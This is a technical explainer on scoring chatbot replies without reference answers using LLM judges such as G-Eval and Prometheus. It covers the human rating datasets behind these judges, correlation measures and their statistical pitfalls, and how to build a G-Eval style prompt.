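# Judging dialogue quality without reference answers: G-Eval, Prometheus and their agreement with people

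## What it means to judge a dialogue without a reference answer

Automatic dialogue evaluation uses a computer program to score a chatbot's replies. Human ratings remain the standard, but they are slow and expensive to collect, so developers tend to save them for the finished system and rely on automatic scores while they build it. Since 2023 the usual program has been a large language model, called a judge, that reads a conversation and a reply and returns a score. It can score several criteria separately, such as coherence (whether the reply is a valid continuation of the conversation) or engagingness (whether it is interesting or dull). Some judges also receive a reference answer, which is an example of a good reply to compare with. A reference-free judge receives only the conversation and the reply.

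One reason to judge dialogue without a reference answer is that a single message can have many good replies, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. Suppose a user writes that her sister has moved to Lisbon and that she is flying out to visit in March. A chatbot could ask whether she has been to Portugal before, warn her that March is often wet and suggest a raincoat, or ask how long the sisters have been apart. These are all good replies, but they share few words and differ in meaning. If the only reference answer is the question about Portugal, a metric that measures similarity to it will give the raincoat reply a low score.

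Dialogue research ran into the problem because it borrowed its scores from other fields. BLEU, made for machine translation, computes the share of a reply's word sequences, usually up to four words long, that also occur in the reference, and it penalizes short replies. ROUGE-L, made for summaries, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed. Both make sense when the input largely determines the output. Good translations of "I like cheese" overlap heavily in words and meaning, as *Multi-Referenced Training for Dialogue Response Generation* (2020) points out, but in conversation the same sentence may get "Me too" or a completely different reply.

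In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) describe a speaker who suggests seeing a film. The recorded reply turns the idea down and asks for something active. A chatbot's reply that welcomes the idea and mentions a new film about Turing would get a BLEU score of 0. The researchers then compared automatic scores with human ratings, using correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. On Twitter chat, the BLEU variants reached rank correlations between 0.17 and 0.36, and ROUGE reached 0.12. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no score correlated significantly with the human ratings. When the researchers split the human raters into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so inconsistent human ratings cannot explain the weak results.

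Word-overlap scores are also easy to cheat. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) took the ten most common tokens in Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations between people about supplied facts, and joined them into one meaningless reply. They used that reply as the answer every time, and it scored 3.6 points higher than a trained dialogue model on F-1, another overlap score.

One obvious fix is to collect more references. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, paid crowd workers to write four extra replies for each of 6,740 contexts, then scored every chatbot reply against the closest of the five references. For BLEU-2, which counts matching single words and pairs, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.025 to 0.208. That is a real gain, but the best of the eleven metrics they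 tried still reached a correlation of only 0.28, and no set of references can include every good reply.

How useful a reference answer is depends on the kind of conversation. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, argue that references still work for task conversations, such as when someone asks how to make a Caesar salad rather than which salad is nicest. They had GPT-4o answer 100 open-ended questions twice, and did the same with 100 turns from their own task dialogues. The two answers had similar content in 74% of the open-ended cases and 93% of the task cases. It is believable that answers vary less in task conversations, but GPT-4o both wrote and compared the answers, so the figures show how much its own answers vary, which may be much less than people's do.

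The same study also found reference-free judges weak. A similarity score based on embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) correlated at 0.58 with human ratings of content, while the best single judge correlated at 0.40. But the raters were asked how closely each reply matched the human writer's own, so a good reply that differed from the writer's lost marks. This favoured the similarity score. The result is a reason for caution about using reference-free judges when a chatbot must follow a script, but it is much weaker evidence about open conversation.

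### One reply or a whole conversation

A judge can score a single reply in its context, which is turn-level scoring, or a complete conversation, which is dialogue-level scoring. The two can rank the same speakers differently. For *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020), Mehri and Eskenazi had crowd workers rate 124 conversations in which one side was a person or one of two chatbots, Meena and Mitsuku. The workers rated selected replies on eight qualities and each whole conversation on ten others. Meena scored higher than the humans on all eight turn-level qualities, with an overall mark of 4.19 out of 5 against 3.85. Over whole conversations, the humans scored higher on all ten qualities, with an overall mark of 4.60 against 4.11. A slightly dull reply can lead to a better exchange three turns later, an effect that turn-level scoring does not measure.

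In the Topical-Chat ratings collected for USR, replies that people wrote specially for the study averaged 4.80 out of 5 for overall quality, while replies from the original conversations averaged 4.25. Mehri and Eskenazi suspect that the new writers were writing for the raters, while the original speakers cared about the conversation as a whole. BLEU or ROUGE would use the original reply as the reference, though it is only one of many good answers and often not the best.

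A turn-level judge receives the conversation so far, the reply, a statement of the criterion and any particular fact the reply is supposed to use. A rubric, which describes what earns each score, can make the criterion more exact. The judge returns a number, often on a scale of 1 to 3 or 1 to 5, sometimes with a written reason. Many judges instead read two replies and pick the better one. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this form as dominant. It is fine for ranking chatbots, but a developer can't learn from it that both replies were boring.

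### From small trained models to asking for a rating

USR scores replies without a reference by using RoBERTa, a small language model, trained on tasks that need no human scores. One version hides each word of the reply in turn and measures the probability the model assigns to it; an unnatural reply contains many improbable words. Another trains the model to tell the true next reply from one drawn at random. A high probability of "true" suggests that the reply fits the context. It also gives a rough measure of interest, because bland replies appear equally often among the true and random replies in training, so the model learns to give them a probability near 50%. A regression then combines these measures into an overall score, with weights fitted to human ratings. On Topical-Chat, USR's rank correlation with overall quality was 0.42, compared with 0.34 for the best reference-based score,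 METEOR (a relative of BLEU that also accepts synonyms).

UniEval, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, replaced these separate parts with questions. A model called T5 reads the conversation, the reply and a question such as whether this is a coherent response, and the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Nobody had enough human scores to train such a model, so the researchers manufactured bad replies by rule:

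- For coherence, they took a real reply from a different conversation.
- For naturalness, they repeated, deleted or shuffled a stretch of words.
- For engagingness, they had a small chatbot reply after seeing only one sentence, which tends to produce something dull.
- For groundedness (whether the reply uses the fact it was given), they used a sentence from an unrelated set of facts.

Averaged over those criteria, UniEval's rank correlation with the Topical-Chat ratings was 0.58, compared with 0.40 for USR and 0.24 for ROUGE-L. The method's weakness is its reliance on artificial faults. Shuffling the words in a sentence is a crude way to make it unnatural, and modern chatbots rarely produce sentences like that.

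Another line of work calculated scores from an existing model's probabilities, without further training. Mehri and Eskenazi had already tried this in their 2020 study of Meena and Mitsuku, using DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations. They measured how likely DialoGPT was to follow a reply with "Wow! Very interesting" and with "That's really boring", then took the difference. The overall correlation with human ratings was only 0.21 for single replies but 0.44 for whole conversations.

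*GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) generalized the idea. Its prompt contains the task, a plain-language definition of the criterion and the conversation, and the score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the reply's words after that prompt. A new criterion needs only a new definition. The method assumes that a model assigns higher probability to good text than to bad text. This assumption is shaky for dialogue, since a witty reply is often witty because few people would have predicted it. Oddly, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback did worse in most settings than an earlier version.

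The remaining step was to ask the model directly for a rating. In January 2023 *Understanding the Effectiveness of Very Large Language Models on Dialog Evaluation* reported tests on the Meena and Mitsuku conversations, with three rated examples in the prompt. A few months later *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* (2023) compared a prompt ending in "Score:" with the yes-or-no probabilities of older models. In practice the approach took its name from *G-Eval* (2023), by Liu, Iter and colleagues, which has a model such as GPT-4 write a list of evaluation steps and then fill in a rating as if on a form. G-Eval also uses probabilities, but of the ratings 1, 2, 3 and so on rather than of the words in the reply.

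On Topical-Chat, asking GPT-4 outright for a score improved on UniEval, a small trained model, by less than it first appears. G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average rank correlation of 0.588, and the results table in the G-Eval paper lists UniEval at 0.417. But Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.577 for UniEval on the same benchmark. The table's caption lists Spearman and Kendall coefficients, while its column heads read Pearson and Spearman, so the 0.417 is probably a Kendall figure, which normally runs lower, under the wrong heading. If so, GPT-4 was barely ahead. Its practical advantage was that it didn't require constructing 30,000 training examples for each criterion.

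### Prompted and fine-tuned judges

This work produced two kinds of judge. A prompted judge, such as G-Eval, is a general-purpose model that learns how to score only from its instructions. A fine-tuned judge has had further training on examples of scoring, and is usually a small model with weights anyone can download. UniEval was an early model of a similar kind, and Prometheus is the best-known fine-tuned judge built on a chat model.

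With a prompted judge, one can change the criterion by rewriting a paragraph and switch to a better model the day it comes out. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) argues against depending on a company for that model. Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model, and the provider can change it without the user's control, after which new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. The paper also estimates that using GPT-4 to evaluate four models in four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost more than $2,000. *SLMJury* (2026) adds a privacy objection, because the conversations have to leave the user's own network.

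These complaints are about closed models, not prompting itself. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for running judges, includes settings with which open models match or beat closed judges on human preference data without fine-tuning. *SLMJury* likewise finds that small off-the-shelf models can judge reliably, though no single one is best at everything. Openness, a fixed version and low running costs therefore come from having the weights on one's own machine. Fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it makes a small model judge better than the same model would with a good prompt.

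Singh and colleagues note that fine-tuned judges often match larger prompted models and better resist common biases, such as favoring long answers. In their own experiments, though, every judge trained on answers from older, weaker models was less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones, and all did somewhat worse on questions that were not in their training data. The judges chose between two answers to mathematics and knowledge questions, so the size of the loss may not carry over to chat, though the mechanism plausibly does. Using a fixed version of a judge makes scores repeatable, but that version does not adapt as chatbots change.

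Two papers also raise doubts about how widely specialised judges can be used. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned judges did well in particular settings but did not become general substitutes for GPT-4. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), which tested Prometheus 2, the successor to Prometheus, among other judges, concludes that most specialised judges are too limited for general use.

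The label "reference-free" is misleading for Prometheus, which takes an instruction, the response to be scored, a rubric and a reference answer that would earn full marks. It returns written feedback and then a score from 1 to 5. Kim and colleagues included the reference answer so that a small model would not have to work out a good answer itself. The claim that Prometheus equals GPT-4 holds only when both the rubric and the reference answer are supplied.

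Prometheus uses a reference less strictly than BLEU does. For every training instruction, GPT-4 wrote two different answers worth a 5, one to serve as the reference and one to be scored, so the training data includes many replies that differ from the reference and still deserve top marks. But someone must supply a reference for every turn of every conversation, and in open chat it is only one of many good replies. Without a reference, Prometheus still returns a score, but a less accurate one, because its training always included one.

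## Collecting human ratings and calculating agreement

Testing a judge requires replies that people have already rated. Many papers on dialogue judges rely on the same small set of ratings, which Mehri and Eskenazi collected for USR. The set covers 360 replies from Topical-Chat and 300 from PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which each speaker plays a character described in a few short statements.

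### The replies and the raters

For Topical-Chat, the researchers drew 60 conversation contexts at random from a test set, each with a fact that the next reply was supposed to use. They collected six replies to each context. The original speaker wrote one, and a person wrote another for the study. A single small model trained on Topical-Chat generated the other four. For one reply it always took the most probable word, and for the other three it drew at random from a shortlist of probable words, with a longer shortlist each time. Each of the 60 PersonaChat contexts had five replies, two by people and three by older models. The researchers left out a fourth model because it may have seen test conversations during training (data leakage).

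The model replies to Topical-Chat were poor. Raters marked only 48 to 60% of them as understandable, depending on how the model chose its words, compared with 95% of the original replies and 99% of the new human ones. This was acceptable because the researchers wanted replies of varying quality rather than a good chatbot. But a judge can reach a fairly high correlation with the human ratings on this data largely by telling human writing from poor machine writing.

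Six dialogue researchers rated the replies, three to each reply, although one passage of the paper gives five raters for Topical-Chat. Mehri and Eskenazi chose researchers over crowd workers because the instructions were long, they wanted a trial round followed by a discussion, and collecting many ratings from a few people would let them study each rater's habits. In the trial round, every rater scored 30 replies to five contexts. The team then calculated agreement, discussed the results and revised the instructions, for example by changing the coherence scale from two points to three.

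The final form had six questions. Later papers renamed five of them:

| Original name | Later name | Scale | What the raters decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Understandability | 0–1 | Whether they could tell what the speaker was trying to say |
| Natural | Naturalness | 1–3 | Whether a person would naturally say this |
| Maintains Context | Coherence | 1–3 | Whether the reply is a valid continuation of the conversation |
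| Interesting | Engagingness | 1–3 | Whether the reply is dull or interesting |
| Uses Knowledge | Groundedness | 0–1 | Whether the reply uses the supplied fact well |
| Overall Quality | (unchanged) | 1–5 | Their general impression, given the other answers |

The instructions included examples, which are more informative than the questions. In one, two people are discussing basketball players who go broke after they retire. A reply that agrees and then says *Space Jam* is the highest-grossing basketball film gets 2 for coherence, because it acknowledges the conversation only in a generic way and changes the subject. A reply that mentions the same film as a way for retired players to earn money gets 3. Both replies get 3 for engagingness because they present an interesting fact. A reply that says "I love Tom Brady" twice gets 2 for engagingness, and simple agreement gets 1.

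### What the criteria measure

*Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (Deng, Tan and colleagues, 2021) called "Interesting" engagingness and "Uses Knowledge" groundedness. Zhong and colleagues renamed all five criteria for UniEval the following year, and the new names remained in use. *The Oracle Has Spoken* (2025), which scores the Pythia family of language models with UniEval, reports the same five.

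The dialogue ratings do not cover fluency. Zhong and colleagues use the term only for news summaries, where it means the quality of the individual sentences. Naturalness ratings are not a substitute, because a fluent reply can still be unnatural. In an example from the raters' instructions, one speaker says that there is no star in their religion and asks about the other person's, and the reply is that it was back in 1975. The reply is fluent but gets the lowest mark for naturalness because nobody would say it at that point. To check whether a judge of dialogue fluency works, a developer therefore has to collect new ratings.

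Some later definitions have also moved away from the question the raters answered. *X-Eval* (2023) defines coherence as consistent connection throughout a conversation, which applies to a whole dialogue rather than one reply. Its definition of engagingness includes encouraging further interaction, whereas the raters only judged whether a reply was dull. It also adds fluency as a separate dialogue criterion, but the definition includes "the naturalness of the language used", so it overlaps with naturalness. Such rewording can reduce a judge's agreement with people without making the judge any worse. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) found that one judge's correlation with human ratings of news summaries fell significantly when the criteria in its prompt differed from the raters' instructions.

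The engagingness ratings also track reply length surprisingly closely. Deng and colleagues tested word count alone as a score, expecting little from it, but it correlated well with engagingness on both datasets. On PersonaChat it did far better than any earlier metric. Their own score estimated, word by word, how well the conversation and the supplied facts supported the reply. Summing the word scores gave a Pearson correlation with engagingness of 0.53 on PersonaChat and 0.52 on Topical-Chat. Averaging them, which removes the advantage of long replies, lowered the correlation to 0.18 and 0.32. The rating instructions probably explain much of this, since they gave top marks to replies that present an interesting fact, and stating a fact takes more words than simply agreeing. A plain word count is therefore a useful baseline for checking whether an engagingness judge measures more than length.

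UniEval's engagingness score depends on the reply's length because it adds up the scores of the reply's sentences. In the Pythia results, engagingness ranges from about 6 to 14, while the other criteria stay below 1. The overall score is the average of the five criteria, so it mostly reflects engagingness.

A judge can also agree with people on a criterion it wasn't built to measure. Zhong and colleagues trained one version of UniEval on naturalness alone, yet its scores had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the engagingness ratings, higher than USR's 0.47. The instructions told raters to keep the criteria separate, but good replies tend to be good in several ways at once, and the human replies here were better than the machine replies in every way. Comparing a judge's coherence scores with the ratings for the other criteria too can help show whether it measures coherence in particular. If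 the scores match the naturalness ratings equally well, the judge is probably measuring general quality.

### How well the raters agreed

Mehri and Eskenazi measured inter-annotator agreement by calculating the correlation between each pair of raters and averaging over the pairs. They preferred this to Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement on categories, because a correlation takes into account that 4 is closer to 5 than 1 is. The Spearman correlations were:

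| Criterion | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Naturalness | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Coherence | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Engagingness | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Groundedness | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Overall quality | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Raters can agree on most answers and still have a correlation as low as the 0.30 for understandability on PersonaChat. The language in PersonaChat is simple, and about 96% of the ratings were positive. At that rate, two raters who give the same answer about 95% of the time would have a correlation of about 0.30. The few exceptions mostly needed background knowledge, such as knowing that "cod" can stand for the video game *Call of Duty*, and the raters did not all know the same things.

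Engagingness is a matter of taste. Mehri and Eskenazi note that some people find football interesting and others don't, so they gave raters a rigid definition to limit such differences. The definition worked better on Topical-Chat than on PersonaChat. They do not explain the gap, but they had written the questions for Topical-Chat, where replies draw on trivia about films and sport. It is harder to judge whether a PersonaChat speaker's remark about their own hobbies counts as an interesting fact.

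Agreement on overall quality was among the highest, even though its instructions were the loosest. The researchers suggest that ambiguity in the separate criteria matters less when a rater gives a general impression. However, a regression for each rater showed that one gave most weight to naturalness, while another paid more attention to groundedness. Two people can both give a reply a 4 for partly different reasons, so a judge that predicts overall quality well may do little to help a developer decide what to fix.

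### Three ways to calculate a correlation

Papers report the agreement between a judge and human raters with three coefficients, each ranging from −1 to 1. Below, x is the average human rating of a reply and y is the judge's score.

Pearson r measures how closely the scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Spearman ρ replaces the scores with their ranks and applies the same formula, so it ignores the distances between scores. When no two scores are equal, it simplifies to 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a reply's two ranks and n is the number of replies. Kendall τ is the number of pairs of replies that the judge puts in the right order minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs.

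Suppose people and a judge have scored five replies on a scale of 1 to 5. The last column contains the judge's scores rounded to whole numbers.

| Reply | Human average | Judge | Judge, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1.8 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

The unrounded judge makes one ordering mistake, placing A above B. For Pearson, the numerator is 7.8 and the two sums in the denominator are 10 each, so r = 7.8 / √100 = 0.78. For Spearman, A and B are each one rank out of place, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. For Kendall, nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. Pearson is the lowest because the judge gave D a 1.8, which barely affects the order but is far from a straight line. Because Kendall is usually lower than Spearman, a τ of 0.45 and a ρ of 0.55 may come from equally good judges.

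Rounding makes A and B tie, and C and D as well. Spearman gives tied replies the average of the ranks they share. The usual form of Kendall, τ-b, leaves tied pairs out of the count and uses a smaller denominator. Eight pairs are in the right order and none is in the wrong order, so τ-b = 8 / √(10 × 8) = 0.89. Spearman rises to 0.95 and Pearson to 0.87. All three coefficients go up even though the rounded scores contain less information, because rounding turned the judge's only misordered pair into a tie.

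That result is specific to the example of five replies, and finer scores usually help with real data. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) had models score news summaries and translations up to ten times each and averaged the results, which produces more possible values and fewer ties. The Pearson and Spearman correlations with human ratings rose as they averaged more scores, but Kendall hardly changed. A paper that reports only Kendall may therefore not show the benefit of averaging a judge's scores.

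Human ratings also contain many ties. Three raters using a 0–1 scale can produce only four different averages, so among six replies to the same context at least two must have equal groundedness ratings. A scale of 1 to 3 allows seven averages, and a scale of 1 to 5 allows thirteen. If every reply in a group has the same rating, the correlation is undefined because the formulas divide by zero, and the researcher has to decide whether to skip the group.

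It is also worth checking which coefficient a table contains, because the G-Eval paper is not the only one where coefficients were probably mixed up. In the main text of Mehri and Eskenazi's paper, METEOR has a Spearman correlation of 0.34 and a Pearson correlation of 0.39 for overall quality on Topical-Chat, but in the appendix the two numbers are swapped. If the appendix is right, USR's lead over METEOR in Spearman correlation shrinks from 0.08 to 0.03.

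### The ceiling that rater noise sets

Even a perfect judge would not reach a correlation of 1 with the average of three human ratings, because that average is inexact. One can use the agreement between raters to estimate the highest correlation to expect. The figures in this subsection come from applying standard formulas to Mehri and Eskenazi's data and do not appear in their paper.

Treat each rating as the reply's true quality plus a random error that differs from rater to rater. If two raters correlate at r, then true quality accounts for a share r of the variation in one person's ratings, and error for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging three ratings leaves the first part unchanged and divides the error by three. The share of true quality in the average, which statisticians call its reliability, is then

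R = r / [r + (1 − r)/3] = 3r / (1 + 2r)

A judge that tracked true quality perfectly would have a correlation of √R with the average human rating. For naturalness, r is 0.487, so R is 0.74 and the maximum expected correlation is 0.86. For groundedness, r is 0.709 and the maximum is 0.94.

The same reasoning gives a second, lower standard. If a fourth researcher, as consistent as the other three, had rated all the replies, that researcher's ratings would correlate with the average of the first three at √(r × R), which is 0.60 for naturalness. A judge that reached this correlation would agree with the average as well as another researcher would.

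The last column below has the rank correlations that *OpeNLGauge* (2025) reports for a GPT-4 judge on the same data:

| Criterion (Topical-Chat) | Two raters | Fourth rater | Ceiling | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Engagingness | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Groundedness | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

On these figures, GPT-4 matched a fourth researcher on coherence and groundedness and clearly outperformed a fourth researcher on naturalness and engagingness. This is possible because a single person's ratings are noisy. GPT-4 falls furthest below the ceiling on coherence, by 0.21, and the raters' noise cannot explain that gap. It is slightly closer to the ceiling on naturalness than on groundedness, though a developer who saw only the raw correlations might conclude the opposite.

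The ceiling is approximate. The formulas assume Pearson correlations, though Mehri and Eskenazi's Pearson and Spearman figures are almost identical. The formulas also assume that the raters' errors are independent. These raters were colleagues who had discussed the instructions together, so the calculation treats any preference they all shared as true quality, though ordinary users may not share it. The real ceiling is probably lower for a judge meant to predict what users think.

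The calculation is most useful for planning. If a trial round finds agreement of only 0.30 between pairs of raters, as for understandability on PersonaChat, then with three raters per reply a judge's correlation with the average rating can be at most about 0.75. Rewriting the question then makes more sense than looking for a better judge.

### Pooling replies or comparing them within a context

A correlation also depends on which replies one compares. The simplest method is to pool all 360 replies and calculate a single correlation. The alternative is to calculate a correlation over the six replies to each context and average the 60 results. This within-context method tests only whether the judge can order replies to the same conversation, while pooling also tests whether a score means the same thing from one conversation to the next.

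Chiang and Lee published both for the same set of ChatGPT scores on Topical-Chat. The Pearson correlations with human ratings were:

| Criterion | Pooled | Within contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Coherence | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Engagingness | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Groundedness | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Groundedness is the judge's weakest criterion in the first column and its strongest in the second, although both columns use the same judge and ratings. With a prompt that did not restrict ChatGPT to answering with a number, the weakest criterion was naturalness in the pooled results and coherence in the within-context results.

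In an invented example, two contexts have three replies each, and people rate the replies in each context 0, 0 and 1 for groundedness. The judge gives 3, 3 and 4 in the first context and 1, 1 and 2 in the second. Its ranking matches people's in both contexts, so the within-context correlation is 1. When all six replies are pooled, the correlation is 0.43, because the judge scores the bad replies in the first context higher than the good reply in the second.

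Chiang and Lee do not explain why the gap was so large for groundedness. ChatGPT may have generally scored replies higher for some facts than for others, for example when a fact was on the same subject as the conversation, so any reply would seem to touch on it. Differences between raters may also have contributed, because Mehri and Eskenazi assigned raters to each context at random, and one context might get three strict raters and another three lenient ones. This adds noise to the pooled correlation but has little effect on comparisons within a context, where the same people rated all the replies.

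Papers often don't make clear which method they used. *HD-Eval* (2024) describes its results as "dataset (segment) level", which means pooled, but its Topical-Chat table is headed "turn-level", which fits either method. Chiang and Lee explain their choices in an appendix, but their main tables combine a pooled Pearson with a within-context Kendall. For groundedness, they report an r of 0.31 and a τ of 0.57, which is confusing unless the reader knows that the two are calculated over different sets of replies.

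Gao and colleagues tested which method of calculating agreement gives the most stable results, using 32 automatic scores and six datasets, including Mehri and Eskenazi's. In one test they split the data into random halves, ranked the scores on each half by their agreement with human ratings, and measured how well the two rankings matched, where 1 is a perfect match. Pooled Pearson came first with 0.774, and within-context Pearson was close behind with 0.768. Pooled Pearson was also best at distinguishing one score from another. The differences are too small to favor one method, so the choice should depend on what the judge is for.

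The within-context correlation matters most if the judge will pick the best of several candidate replies or compare two chatbots on the same conversations. A judge that monitors a chatbot in use and flags every reply scoring below 2 needs a good pooled correlation, because each conversation has only one reply and the threshold has to mean the same thing in all of them. The ChatGPT judge in the table would be reasonable at choosing the best-grounded of six replies but poor at flagging ungrounded ones.

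A third method averages each chatbot's scores over all contexts and correlates the averages with the human averages. This system-level correlation suits leaderboards and is often high. USR's Spearman correlation was a perfect 1.0 on both datasets. But after Mehri and Eskenazi removed the original human replies, which the word-overlap scores had used as references, only five sources of replies remained on Topical-Chat and four on PersonaChat. The word-overlap score F-1 also ranked the four PersonaChat sources perfectly, although its correlation over single replies was below 0.15. Four sources can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a random ranking would match the human one 1 time in 24. In Gao and colleagues' split-half test, system-level Spearman was the least consistent of the twelve measures, at 0.485.

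### How many replies a claim needs

A correlation from a sample is an estimate, and with few replies it is a rough one. The usual way to calculate a margin is Fisher's transformation: convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert both results back. If a judge has a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval depends on the number of independent replies as follows:

| Independent replies | 95% interval for r = 0.6 |
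|---|---|
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 60 | 0.41 to 0.74 |
| 180 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| 360 | 0.53 to 0.66 |

A small team can rate about 30 replies in an afternoon. With so few, a judge whose measured agreement with the raters is 0.6 could be nearly useless or close to the best published results. Thirty replies are enough to discover that a question confuses the raters, but too few to choose between two judges.

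The interval in the last row is too narrow for Topical-Chat, because the 360 replies come from only 60 contexts. Replies to the same context share a conversation, a fact and usually the same three raters, so a sixth reply to one context adds less information than a reply to a new one. In the worst case, only the first reply to each context adds information, which leaves 60 independent observations and an interval from 0.41 to 0.74. The correct width is somewhere between the two.

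Resampling whole contexts gives a better interval than either row. Each round draws 60 contexts at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, keeps all six replies to each, and recalculates the correlation. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the correlations form the interval. This works for both pooled and within-context correlations. It is especially important for within-context correlations, because a correlation of 0.6 from one context with six replies has an interval from about −0.41 to 0.95, and the figure is usable only when averaged over many contexts.

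When two judges score the same replies, an unusually difficult set lowers both correlations together, so a difference between them can be real even when their separate intervals overlap. Chiang and Lee used Williams's test, which accounts for the correlation between the two judges, and found that differences of less than 0.025 between two versions of a prompt were not statistically significant. *HD-Eval* held out half of each dataset for testing, which leaves about 180 Topical-Chat replies, and reports an average rank correlation of up to 0.64, compared with 0.59 for a GPT-4 judge. A lead of that size on so few replies needs a paired test before anyone pays for the higher-scoring judge.

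Someone collecting new ratings has to choose between more raters and more conversations. Going from three raters to five on a criterion like naturalness raises the ceiling from 0.86 to 0.91, but the number of contexts stays small. With a budget of 1,080 ratings, the total for one question on Topical-Chat, one or two replies from each of several hundred conversations would usually be better than six from each of 60. The exception is a judge that will choose between candidate replies, since testing it requires several replies to the same context. In either case, two or three people should rate at least part of the set, because the ceiling can't be estimated without overlapping ratings.

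## Building a prompted judge: G-Eval and its variants

Once a developer has a set of human ratings, the easiest judge to try is a prompted one, which takes a page of text and a few lines of code. G-Eval is the usual starting point. Liu and colleagues built it from three parts: a prompt that states the task and the criterion, a list of evaluation steps that the model writes, and a formula that turns the model's output into a score. They tested it on both news summaries and dialogue, but some of the evidence about the separate parts comes only from summaries.

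### What goes into the prompt

The prompt begins with a task description. For dialogue, it tells the model that it will be given a conversation, a possible next reply and a fact that the reply concerns, and that it should rate the reply on one metric. The prompt then gives the criterion for that metric, its scale and a line on what each score means. A developer can take the criterion for the Topical-Chat ratings almost directly from the instructions Mehri and Eskenazi gave their raters.

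G-Eval scores one criterion per prompt, so four criteria take four prompts. A single prompt for all four would take less computation, but a reply that is good in one way might then get higher marks for everything. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human raters since 1920. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate prompts for this reason, citing several studies that found related effects in language models.

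To get the evaluation steps, the developer sends the model the task description and the criterion, followed by the line "Evaluation Steps:", and the model continues with a numbered list. The developer pastes that list into the prompt and uses it for every reply. Liu and colleagues call this auto chain-of-thought, which is confusing because chain-of-thought usually means that a model reasons in writing about a particular case before answering. Here the model writes the steps before it has received any reply, and it writes no reasoning when it scores one.

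Last come the conversation, the fact, the reply and a form with one blank. The complete prompt for naturalness looks like this, slightly reworded from the version that Chiang and Lee used:

> You will see a conversation between two people and one possible reply for the next turn. The reply concerns an interesting fact, which you will also see. Rate the reply on one metric. Read these instructions carefully and refer back to them as needed.
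>
> Evaluation criterion:
>
> Naturalness (1–3): Is the reply naturally written?
>
> - 1 (bad): the reply is unnatural.
> - 2 (ok): the reply is strange, but not entirely unnatural.
> - 3 (good): the reply is natural.
>
> Evaluation steps:
>
> 1. Read the conversation.
> 2. Read the possible reply.
> 3. Judge how natural the reply is, using the criterion above.
> 4. Give a rating of 1, 2 or 3.
>
> Conversation: *(the conversation so far)*
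>
> Fact: *(the supplied fact)*
>
> Reply: *(the reply to score)*
>
> Evaluation form (scores ONLY):
>
> Naturalness:

The next thing the model writes should be the score. The original wording also includes an instruction to keep the document open while reviewing, which makes sense only for a person at a screen. The four steps add nothing to the criterion, and Chiang and Lee note that such steps often just paraphrase it. They can also conflict with the rest of the prompt. In the engagingness prompt that Liu and colleagues print in their appendix, the third step is to explain the rating briefly, but the form at the bottom is for scores only. Chiang and Lee left that step out of their version.

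### From a single digit to a weighted score

The simplest way to get a score from the prompt is to take the digit the model writes. Liu and colleagues noticed two problems with these scores. One digit often dominates, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, so the scores vary too little to follow human ratings closely. Models also tend to return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which produces many ties. If a judge gave the 360 Topical-Chat replies scores of 1, 2 and 3 equally often, about a third of all pairs of replies would tie. If it gave 80% of the replies a 2 and split the rest equally between 1 and 3, about two thirds of the pairs would tie.

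G-Eval therefore uses the probabilities behind the digit. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If s is a score on the scale and p(s) is its probability, then

score = Σ p(s) × s

This is the average score that the model would give over a very large number of attempts.

GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them. They had GPT-4 fill in each form 20 times at a temperature of 1 and used the share of attempts that produced each score as its probability. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. At 0 the model always chooses the most probable token, and at 1 it chooses each token with the probability it assigned to that token.

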